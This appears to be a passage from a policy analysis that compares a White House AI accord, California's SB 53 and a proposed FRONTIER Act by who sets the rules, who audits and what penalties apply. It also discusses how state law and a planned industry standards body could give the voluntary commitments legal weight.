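| | Who sets the rules | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
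|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies, under shared principles | Internal and external auditors | No legal penalty |
| SB 53 | The company, on ten required topics | The Attorney General; no required audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | The company, above a federal minimum | Yearly auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and court orders |

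The accord goes further than California's SB 53 in one respect, since it calls for outside auditors and SB 53 doesn't. But a signatory could hire a lenient auditor, ignore the findings or withdraw, and the accord gives the government no power to respond.

The accord doesn't require companies to announce that they have put the promised controls in place or to add those controls to their frameworks, but state law may give it a little force if they do either. California could treat a false announcement by a large developer as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. A company that copied the controls into its framework would have to follow them and explain any later change.

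Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi. Its standards could gain legal weight because SB 53 requires frameworks to describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If the three companies agreed on demanding tests, a smaller developer would have to explain how it takes them into account, but if they agreed on easy ones, each could cite the other two as proof that its framework met the industry's standard.
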